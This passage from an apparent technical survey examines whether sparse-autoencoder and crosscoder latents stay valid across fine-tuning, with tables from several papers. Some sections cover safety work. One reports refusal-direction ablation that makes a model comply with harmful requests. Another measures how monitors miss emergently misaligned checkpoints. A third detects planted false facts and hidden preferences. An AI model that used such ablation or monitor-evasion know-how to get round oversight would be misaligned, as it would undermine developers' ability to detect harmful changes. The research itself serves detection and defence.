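where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. A score above 1 is worse than giving the mean vector for every token.

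They also count the active latents per token, since an SAE that needs many more latents than it did on the base model describes the activations less well. This count is uninformative for a TopK SAE, which always uses the same number of latents. Finally, they replace the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the prediction loss rises.

The right baseline for a base model SAE's performance on a fine-tuned model is an SAE of the same width, trained the same way on the fine-tuned model itself. The original SAE's performance on the base model is a worse baseline because the fine-tuned model's activations may be harder or easier for any SAE to reconstruct.

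Researchers first ran this test systematically in 2024, on the base and chat versions of three models. A chat model is a base model fine-tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions. The researchers used general text to train an SAE on a middle layer of each version's residual stream. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
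|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

Although the base SAE seems to have a better loss on the chat model than on its own model, it performs slightly worse there than the chat SAE, with a quarter more active latents and eight points less variance explained. The small difference in loss between the two SAEs suggests that the later layers make little use of much of what the base SAE misses. Transfer from the chat model to the base model works less well, so any claim that SAEs transfer between two models should include the direction.

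Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results to Mistral. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, probably because the weights of its base and chat versions differ far more than those of other such pairs.

Comparing the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's takes little compute and can warn of such failures. In a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's, and the variance explained by a base SAE fell from 68% to 58%. In a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the average cosine similarity was only 0.67 and the FVU rose to about 11. That Gemma model was fine-tuned from the chat version, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the SAE's base model.

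Even the successful results exclude a few activations. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, about 0.2% of activation vectors are extremely long, nearly all of them at newlines or at the start-of-text token. The base SAE can't reconstruct them, and including them raises its average squared error from about 1,300 to over 724,000. Errors at these positions also affect the model's later computations, so an engineer splicing a transferred SAE into a working model can't simply skip these activations.

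### Separating new text from a new model

Chat models also process different text from base models, and an SAE may work less well on unfamiliar text even if the model hasn't changed. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the two effects separately on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths in each base model, using 2 billion tokens of ordinary text.

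Switching the base model's input from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 points. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 points, so most of the increase came from the change in text. The Qwen models showed almost no increase from either change, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

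The transferred SAEs left about 9 percentage points more variance unexplained than SAEs trained on the chat models. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the chat SAEs had also trained on conversations. But they had trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, so equal training might have widened the gap. Training an SAE on the base model's activations for chat conversations would separate the effect of the model from that of the training text.

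### Good reconstruction with different meanings

Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular latents, one that fires on base64 text and one that fires on legal citations. Fine-tuning then swaps the two directions, so that the model represents base64 text along the old citation direction and citations along the old base64 direction. The frozen SAE still reconstructs every activation exactly with the same number of active latents, so its loss does not rise. But a monitor that uses the base64 latent now flags legal citations and misses base64 text.

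A complete exchange is unlikely in practice, but a latent's label becomes unreliable even if the latent just starts firing on some new inputs or stops firing on some old ones. The three measures in the transfer test might not reveal this, because they assess the sum of the latents' contributions.

Accurate reconstruction can also hide a new feature. Suppose two of the SAE's latents have decoder directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and fine-tuning creates a feature for harmful requests in the direction $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$. The frozen SAE reconstructs this feature perfectly by activating both latents. A researcher would see two familiar latents in an unfamiliar combination and could conclude that the model had learned nothing new. A rise in the number of active latents would hint at the change, but a TopK SAE fixes that number.

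Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones, a process they call feature drift. Their evidence is that the base SAE reconstructs chat activations well while using different latents. But in the example with $d_1$ and $d_2$, the same evidence would appear if the model had created a new feature, so the base dictionary's ability to express a feature doesn't establish that the base model represented it.

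To measure the drift, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of ordinary text through both models of each pair and selected the tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each selected token, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each token activates 100 latents in each model, about 18 to 67 of them were active in both.

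The figures apply only to the tokens that had changed most, and the overlap is probably higher in the rest of the text. They also count a barely active latent the same as a dominant one. If fine-tuning changes the activation slightly, latents near the TopK cutoff can enter or leave the active set with little effect on the reconstruction. Measuring the overlap again after adding random vectors of the same length as the real changes to the base model's activations would show how much turnover to expect from any change of that size.

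### Latents that respond to harmful requests

A case study of refusal gives more evidence that fine-tuning changes when latents fire. Earlier work found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction makes the model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B from the decoder directions of an SAE trained on the base model.

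Only five of the 64 latents whose activations rose most on harmful requests in the chat model were also among the 64 that rose most in the base model. The best non-negative combination of the chat model's 64 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's 64.

They then tested both combinations on the chat model. On 100 harmful requests, removing the combination chosen from the chat model reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true refusal direction. Removing the base model's combination reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat model's combination to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, while adding the base model's caused them less than 5% of the time.

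So the base SAE can express enough of the refusal direction to control the behavior, even though its best combination of latents leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. The experiment doesn't show what the 64 latents represented before fine-tuning. If a latent didn't activate on harmful requests in the base model but does in the chat model, a description written for the base model omits the behavior that makes the latent important.

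The two lists may also differ because some latents responded to the difference in prompt format. The chat model received its requests inside the usual chat template, while the base model, which has no template, received each request followed by a line break.

### When the model keeps its shape but the latents change

Fine-tuning an image model shows more clearly how reconstruction and latent identity can change separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They trained a TopK SAE on the original model's image representations and applied it to versions fine-tuned in different ways to classify images.

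The comparison includes centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change CKA. In the table, overlap is the share of the original model's latents that the fine-tuned model preserves.

| Version of CLIP | CKA with original | FVU | Latent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
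| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on any change in representation | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Penalty on newly active latents | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Ordinary fine-tuning broke the SAE completely. A mere rotation of the activation space would have left CKA at 1, so the change went deeper.

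The version with a penalty on any change is more surprising. It is almost identical to the original by CKA and FVU, yet a third of the latents differ. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction would have concluded that the old labels were safe to use.

The last version was fine-tuned with SAE-FT, the method Morelli and colleagues propose. SAE-FT uses the frozen SAE during fine-tuning and penalizes the model when an image activates latents that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning. It also penalizes changes in representation that the SAE's dictionary can't express. The aim is for the model to learn by adjusting the strength of latents that were already active. In one example, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its "schooner" latent was stronger than its "pirate ship" latent. After fine-tuning, both latents were still active, but "pirate ship"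 was stronger and the model classified the image correctly.

SAE-FT had the highest average accuracy in the ImageNet comparison, at 64.6%, but the plain penalty on change reached 64.5%. SAE-FT's main advantage is that its changes are easier to describe. Training directly rewards high overlap, so the overlap of 0.78 isn't independent evidence that fine-tuning naturally reuses old features. Even with this reward, about a fifth of the latents changed.

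### Does every change in latents come from the model?

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, argues that because the SAE's weights are frozen, any change in its output reflects a genuine shift in the model's representation. This is true in the narrow sense that a frozen SAE computes a fixed function, so its output can change only if its input does. But a change in the input does not necessarily mean that the features have changed.

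Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned model, separately on four tasks, including logical inference, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. He ran the same test examples through the model before and after fine-tuning, and applied an SAE trained on the starting model to both sets of activations. The cosine similarity between the model's activations stayed at 0.960 or above in every case, but the similarity between the SAE's latent activations was much lower. After fine-tuning on logical inference, it was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. The paper's introduction gives 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 for the same task and doesn't explain the difference.

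Such a gap can arise from a real change that barely affects the raw cosine. Suppose a token's activation is $(10, 2, 0)$ before fine-tuning and $(10, 0, 2)$ afterwards, and the first coordinate is 10 for every token. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.96, because the large shared coordinate dominates. An SAE can reconstruct that coordinate with its bias and use latents only for the other two. The latent activations are then $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and their cosine of 0 correctly reflects the change.

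But the SAE can also make a small change look large. The SAEs in Chopra's experiments use JumpReLU. If a latent's threshold is 2 and the encoder's value falls by about 5%, from 2.05 to 1.95, the latent's activation drops from 2.05 to 0.

A worse problem arises if the encoder receives activations outside the range it was trained on. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $v$ to every activation, and the next layer learns to subtract it. The model still distinguishes the same inputs and behaves the same way. But suppose a latent fires when its encoder value exceeds 2, and that value used to be around 0 on most text. If $v$ adds 3 to the value, the latent now fires on almost all text. A researcher who trusted the latent's label would report that fine-tuning had greatly amplified an unrelated concept.

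The CLIP results illustrate this difficulty. After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE has an FVU of 1.28, so it no longer describes the activations at all, and its latents are weak evidence about which concepts remain. Morelli and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap of 0.19 in this case as the loss of about 80% of the model's concepts. The overlap of 0.67 under the plain penalty is more credible, because the SAE still reconstructs those activations about as well as the original ones.

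Chopra doesn't report reconstruction error for the fine-tuned models, so it's unclear which of these cases the Gemma results resemble. Some of the findings fit a broad shift in activations that pushes unrelated latents across their thresholds. In layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in how activations changed, depending on the task. Many of the latents that switched on or off were unrelated to the training task. After fine-tuning on logical inference, for example, 40% of those examined in layer 22 concerned computer code.

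These percentages come from very few latents, because the analysis examines only the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change. This also undermines Chopra's conclusion that safety training affects early layers more than other training does. Chopra bases that conclusion on 30 latents switching in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, but these totals reflect the ten latents examined for each of the three unusual directions in layer 7 and the one in layer 22.

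Agreement between latents also depends on what researchers average over. In a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, the firing patterns of individual latents before and after fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.96, even though the model's activations had moved about as far, by cosine, as those in layer 22 of Gemma. This correlation compares one latent across many tokens, while Chopra's measure compares all latents on one token. The models, layers and SAEs also differ, so neither result shows how much drift to expect in general.

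### Where the changes concentrate

If fine-tuning preserves the meaning of most latents and changes how only a few are used, researchers could examine those few by hand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*SAE as a Crystal Ball*, 2026) looked for this pattern after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 math problems with worked solutions. In an SAE with 28,672 latents on layer 25, the 100 that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change.

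Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics, while removing random latents did little harm. This suggests that the changed latents matter for the task. Random latents are a weak control, though, because a latent that fires often and strongly can change more, and removing it would probably do more damage whatever it represents. Removing equally active latents that had not changed would be a fairer comparison.

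Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict, before any fine-tuning, which latents would change. They put worked solutions into the original model's prompt and recorded which latents responded most. Of the 100 latents with the largest predicted changes, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. The overlap was 62 for fine-tuning on code and 57 for fine-tuning on health conversations.

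The model's accuracy in a subject, such as engineering or law, tended to change more after fine-tuning when worked examples from that subject had a stronger effect on the latents predicted to change. The correlations were above 0.7, but they include only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes in accuracy, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. The method worked poorly for reinforcement learning, where the latents predicted to change overlapped much less with those that did.

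A longer prompt changed many of the same latents as fine-tuning did, and a prompt can't create a new feature in a model whose weights are fixed. For those latents, at least, the drift may reflect only a change in how readily the model uses features it already had. Zhang and colleagues assume that each latent keeps its meaning throughout, but they did not test this on the fine-tuned model. They could have compared the texts that most strongly activate each of the 100 latents before and after fine-tuning.

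### Frozen autoencoders as monitors

A developer might also apply a frozen SAE at every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run to detect harmful changes as they happen. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes this as a baseline in a test of monitoring methods. Emergent misalignment is when a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

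They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Their own monitor measures how the average activation moves along seven directions chosen in advance, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each method, they fitted a predictor on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. The table shows the best version of each method.

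| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the seven main directions of change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Distance moved, regardless of direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Latents of an SAE trained on the original model | 31.8% | 19.9% |

Other versions of the SAE monitor missed up to 41.9%. The SAE therefore did worse than simply measuring how far the average activation had moved.

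How Nghiem and colleagues used the SAE may explain part of this. They fed it the difference between the average activations at a checkpoint and in the original model, which is very different from the whole activation vectors it was trained on. Encoding the activations at each checkpoint first and then comparing the latents would be closer to what the SAE was trained to do.

The trait directions probably also did better than the SAE latents because they were more relevant to misalignment. Using few directions was not enough, since seven directions for neutral qualities such as formality and humor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The SAE was trained to reconstruct activations in general, and most of its latents may have no connection to misalignment. A fairer test of SAEs would choose latents in advance by their meaning, as the researchers did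 with the traits. The engineer's base64 monitor uses a latent chosen this way.

The total amount of drift doesn't reliably indicate misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama and Qwen models, training on harmless answers moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as training on dangerous ones, but produced almost no misalignment. A monitor that counted changed latents could easily flag harmless training.

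### Training the autoencoder further

If a frozen SAE no longer fits the new model, a little more training on that model's activations can repair it. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, 5 million tokens were enough to bring the base SAE close to a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. These results include the activation vectors with very large norms that the frozen SAE couldn't handle.

| SAE applied to the chat model | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
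|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, frozen | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Base SAE after 5 million more tokens | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Chat SAE trained from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

The repaired SAE needs less than 1% as much training and uses fewer active latents, though it reconstructs slightly less well. Its latents keep their old numbers, so their existing descriptions provide a starting point.

But the repair has the same weakness as SAE-Track, since a latent may remain only because it was carried over from the base model's autoencoder. With so little further training, this is probably true of most latents. The engineer would still need to check that her latent fires on base64 in the new model and on little else.

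Further training of an SAE also changes its latents, and these changes can be informative if their cause is known. A decoder direction might rotate because the model changed, because the text changed, or because training continued. Anthropic's stage-wise diffing separates the first two causes by fine-tuning one SAE on the new model and the new data in separate steps.

Suppose researchers train an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then train it further on the base model with the fine-tuning text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with that same fine-tuning text. If a latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.97 with its earlier version after the text changes, but only 0.60 after the model changes, the change of model is the more likely cause of the shift. Researchers can check this by making the two changes in the opposite order, because a latent that responds to the model should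 shift when the model changes in either order.

A third run, with the same model and the same text, would measure how far latents move from additional training alone. Each latent's movement also has to be compared with that of the others, since a rotation of the whole activation space would turn every decoder direction. A latent that turns much further than most is a better candidate for a real change in the model.

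Stage-wise diffing still starts from an SAE trained on the base model. If fine-tuning creates a new feature, the SAE can represent it only by altering latents it already has, including any that were inactive. A crosscoder trained on both models from the beginning can give the new feature its own latent.

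## Shared dictionaries for pairs of models

A latent that a crosscoder assigns to the fine-tuned model may represent a new feature or one that the base model already had. If the latent's decoder norm is close to zero in the base model, the latent adds almost nothing to that model's reconstruction, but this doesn't establish that fine-tuning created the feature.

However, a zero norm for the base model only means that the crosscoder doesn't use the latent to reconstruct that model's activations, which may still contain the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They call a latent chat-only if its decoder norm in the base model is at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. In a crosscoder trained with the usual L1 penalty, most chat-only latents were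 also present in the base model.

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

One cause is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes a small but real contribution all the way to zero. Suppose that, wherever a latent fires, the chat model's activations contain its feature as a vector of length 1 and the base model's contain it as a vector of length 0.25. If the crosscoder adds a vector of length $c$ where the true length is $s$, the loss is

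$$(s-c)^2 + \lambda c,$$

which is lowest at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the contribution is 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the same feature at a quarter of the strength.

The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared feature with separate latents for the two models. Because the penalty sums decoder norms, the loss does not favour a single shared latent over two separate ones.

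Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts. Those pairs may reflect a real change, with the two models using the same direction on different inputs.

### Latent scaling

To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues take its firing pattern and its chat decoder vector and ask how well they explain the base model's activations. This test, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that fits best:

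$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\; d_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot a^{\text{base}}(x)}{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_x f_i(x)^2}.$$

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^{\text{base}}/\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ compares the two. A ratio near 0 means that the base model's activations contain almost nothing along this direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means that they contain as much as the chat model's do. Intermediate values are ambiguous. For example, a ratio of 0.3 could mean that the feature is present at 30% strength on every input, or at full strength on 30% of them.

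Two variants of the ratio distinguish the causes. For the error ratio, the researchers subtract what all the other latents reconstruct and fit the latent to the remainder. In the shrinkage example, the remainder has length 0.25 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.25. For the reconstruction ratio, they fit the latent to the crosscoder's reconstructions. This ratio is close to 1 if another latent supplies the feature in the base model, as in decoupling.

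### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on decoder norms and so no longer shrinks weak contributions to zero. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it ranks activations by their value times the sum of the latent's decoder norms and keeps the top $nk$, so that $k$ latents are active per token on average. This makes decoupling wasteful, because two latents that fire together use two of the $nk$ places where a shared latent would use one.

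Both kinds of crosscoder were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. BatchTopK reduced the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134 and the number of base-only latents from 1,437 to 5. The table also includes four other pairs of models. A latent counts as false in the table if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1, fine-tuned only | Of these, false | BatchTopK, fine-tuned only | Of these, false |
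|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further training on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

Although BatchTopK labels fewer latents as chat-only, 301 of its latents in the Gemma comparison had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 latents counted as chat-only, so the norm cutoff must have missed more than half of the 301. The last two rows are less encouraging, because a crosscoder that labels no latents will have no false labels even if it misses real differences. Either the extra training created almost no new features, or the crosscoder failed to find them.

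### Do the remaining latents matter?

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the chat-only latents account for differences in behavior. They took the base model's activations, inserted the chat model's version of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the real chat model's.

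For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 latents by decoder norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, inserting the top half reduced the divergence near the start of the response by 50%, while inserting the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. But ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling picked out a group that did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but its decoder norms didn't identify them.

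Many of the BatchTopK latents have clear meanings. One fires when a user asks for the current gold price, which the model can't look up, but not when a user asks what determines the price. Another fires on requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers added its direction to the activations for "How do I make cheese?", the model declined to give instructions, citing safety, and then gave some general information.

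About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those positions, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as inserting the best half of the latents. Much of what looks new may therefore concern the chat format, which the base model had little need to represent.

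The crosscoder also misses a lot, so an important difference between the models may have no latent. Inserting all its latents reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of the response but only 59% over the whole response. Inserting the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the whole-response divergence slightly more than the latents did.

### The bias towards shared latents

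BatchTopK can miss differences between the models because it keeps only a limited number of latents active. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model and by nothing in the base model. BatchTopK would keep the shared latent over the chat-only one because its total reduction is 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the chat-only latent would reduce the chat model's error more.

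Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed the scaling test. Some preference for sharing seems useful because it prevents the crosscoder from representing one feature twice.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, accept more false differences to miss fewer real ones. Their dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some latents for each model. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 latents can read and reconstruct only the first model's activations, another 5% only the second's, and the other 90% are shared. A reserved latent can't reduce the other model's reconstruction error, so training doesn't push it to represent a feature that both models have.

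They first tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known features, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new design recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than the data had features. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared features that had ended up in a reserved latent. Every design learned the exclusive features later in training than the shared ones, as expected from the bias.

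With reserved latents, the decoder norm is no longer evidence of whether a feature is specific to one model, because the researchers fixed it at zero in the other model.

### Differences between unrelated models

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, but the models' tokenizers may split the same text differently. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken pair the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. This procedure aligned about 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

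They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen3-8B. The table lists the main latents they found in the reserved parts of the dictionaries.

| Model | Latent | Effect of adding its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers on sensitive topics |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority |
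| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1 on Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers on sensitive topics |

Subtracting the party-alignment direction in Qwen made its answer about Tiananmen Square more truthful. Subtracting the copyright direction in GPT-OSS-20B stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences. The researchers had looked for political differences because of earlier work, but they hadn't known about the copyright behavior.

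To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder. They mapped the latent's direction from one model to the other, added the original direction to the first model and the mapped direction to the second, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The least similar effects received the top exclusivity score of 5. All the latents in the table scored 5, and reserved latents generally scored higher than latents selected by norm from an ordinary crosscoder.

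A high score shows that the effect didn't transfer, but the map may be the cause. One Llama latent for floating islands scored 5 because Llama began to describe island resorts while Qwen repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen very likely has some representation of islands. As written, the formula for the map also adds the same constant vector to every direction, which could push unrelated latents towards similar effects. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifts into repetitive text about "the user".

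The results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different seeds or numbers of reserved latents, the party-alignment latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent four times. Narrower latents, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most reserved latents don't capture meaningful differences in behavior, and recommend the method as a first screen. They also limit their claim to how the models represent information. Llama may well contain information about the party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

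### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can alter a model's behavior while barely changing its activations. Suppose it affects 1% of tokens, and on those tokens the change has 1% of the activations' usual variance. Representing the change perfectly would reduce the reconstruction error by only 0.01% of the total variance. If a crosscoder leaves more than a tenth of the variance unexplained, improving its shared latents can reduce the error far more.

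Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models. If $a$ is the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (b-a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders. The dictionary has a shared part, with 20% of the latents, and a non-shared part, whose activations are $z_\Delta$. The zero removes the shared latents from this term, so only the non-shared ones can explain the difference. Whatever the two activations have in common cancels in $b-a$, which makes a small change a much larger part of what the crosscoder has to predict.

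The choice of text makes the changes easier to find. Kassem and colleagues collected 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, so the text includes examples of the fine-tuned model's behavior. They then ran both models on every prompt and answer. They also included the fine-tuning data where available, but report similar results without it.

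They tested the method on ten models with known changes:

- Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.
- Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

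For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents whose decoder norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if at least one of these both had a relevant effect when added or subtracted and fired most strongly on relevant text. The method succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, a design by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents succeeded on four. For the version with 200 active latents, the paper gives a total of four successes in one place but lists five in another.

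The other methods failed to find a known change, which is a miss, although Kassem and colleagues call these failures false positives. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how often each method reports a change that didn't happen. Because success was judged with knowledge of the answer, the comparison could also favour any method that surfaces loosely related latents. A separate test helps with this problem by having GPT-5.2 infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from a latent's strongest examples and its effects on the model, without being told the topic. Its scores were similar to the best published results for a method that compares activations without an SAE, except for lower scores on the model that preferred cats.

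To check for false discoveries, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either model. This test is easy to pass because $b-a$ is zero for every input. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same ordinary text in a different order, whose activations would differ without any intended change in behavior.

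Some of the latents could also steer the original model, before fine-tuning. That model gave the correct answer that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but gave the opposite answer once the researchers added the baking latent's direction. Adding the main misalignment latent's direction likewise produced harmful advice in models that had not been trained to give it. The later layers of these models could already respond to such directions, so fine-tuning may have changed when the models use them. But the original models may never have produced the directions on their own, so these results don't establish that they had the features.

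### What "new", "shared" and "lost" require

Suppose the engineer trains a crosscoder on the versions of her model from before and after fine-tuning, and the crosscoder's base64 latent has almost no decoder norm in the earlier version. She should compute the latent's scaling ratios before calling the feature new. If either ratio is high, the earlier model already had the feature.

Low ratios don't show that the earlier model lacked the feature, because latent scaling measures only along the fine-tuned model's direction. If the earlier model represented base64 in a perpendicular direction, and the crosscoder gave that direction its own latent, both ratios could be zero. She could check by training a simple classifier on the earlier model's activations to predict where the latent fires. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the earlier model contained the information, though it may not have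 used it.

The feature may also have existed before fine-tuning but now fire on new inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish this from a new feature, since each latent has a single activation value for both models. Computing the scaling ratio separately for different kinds of text would help. A ratio near 1 on base64 in emails and near 0 on base64 in code would suggest that fine-tuning had extended an existing feature to code. It would also be worth checking whether the latent reappears in crosscoders trained with other seeds.

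Latents labeled "shared" need similar checks. A latent with equal decoder norms contributes equally to both reconstructions, but its two decoder directions can differ. In the Gemma comparison, 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, compared with 61% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's. A researcher should check this cosine before reusing a steering direction. Before reusing a monitor, she should check that the scaling ratio stays near 1 on each kind of text the monitor will process.

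For a "lost" latent, she can run latent scaling in reverse to test whether the earlier model's direction still explains the later model's activations. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and left base-only ones largely unexplored. Activations in the chat version of Gemma also have larger norms, which shifts every latent's relative norm towards the chat model. A feature that weakened during fine-tuning could therefore still look shared, so the BatchTopK crosscoder's count of five base-only latents may understate how much was lost.

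## Comparing independently trained language models

A fine-tuned model inherits features from its base model, and a checkpoint inherits them from the previous checkpoint. Two models trained from different random weights have no common source of features. If their sparse autoencoder latents match, either similar training led both models to the same features or the comparison method produced the match.

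### Two small transformers

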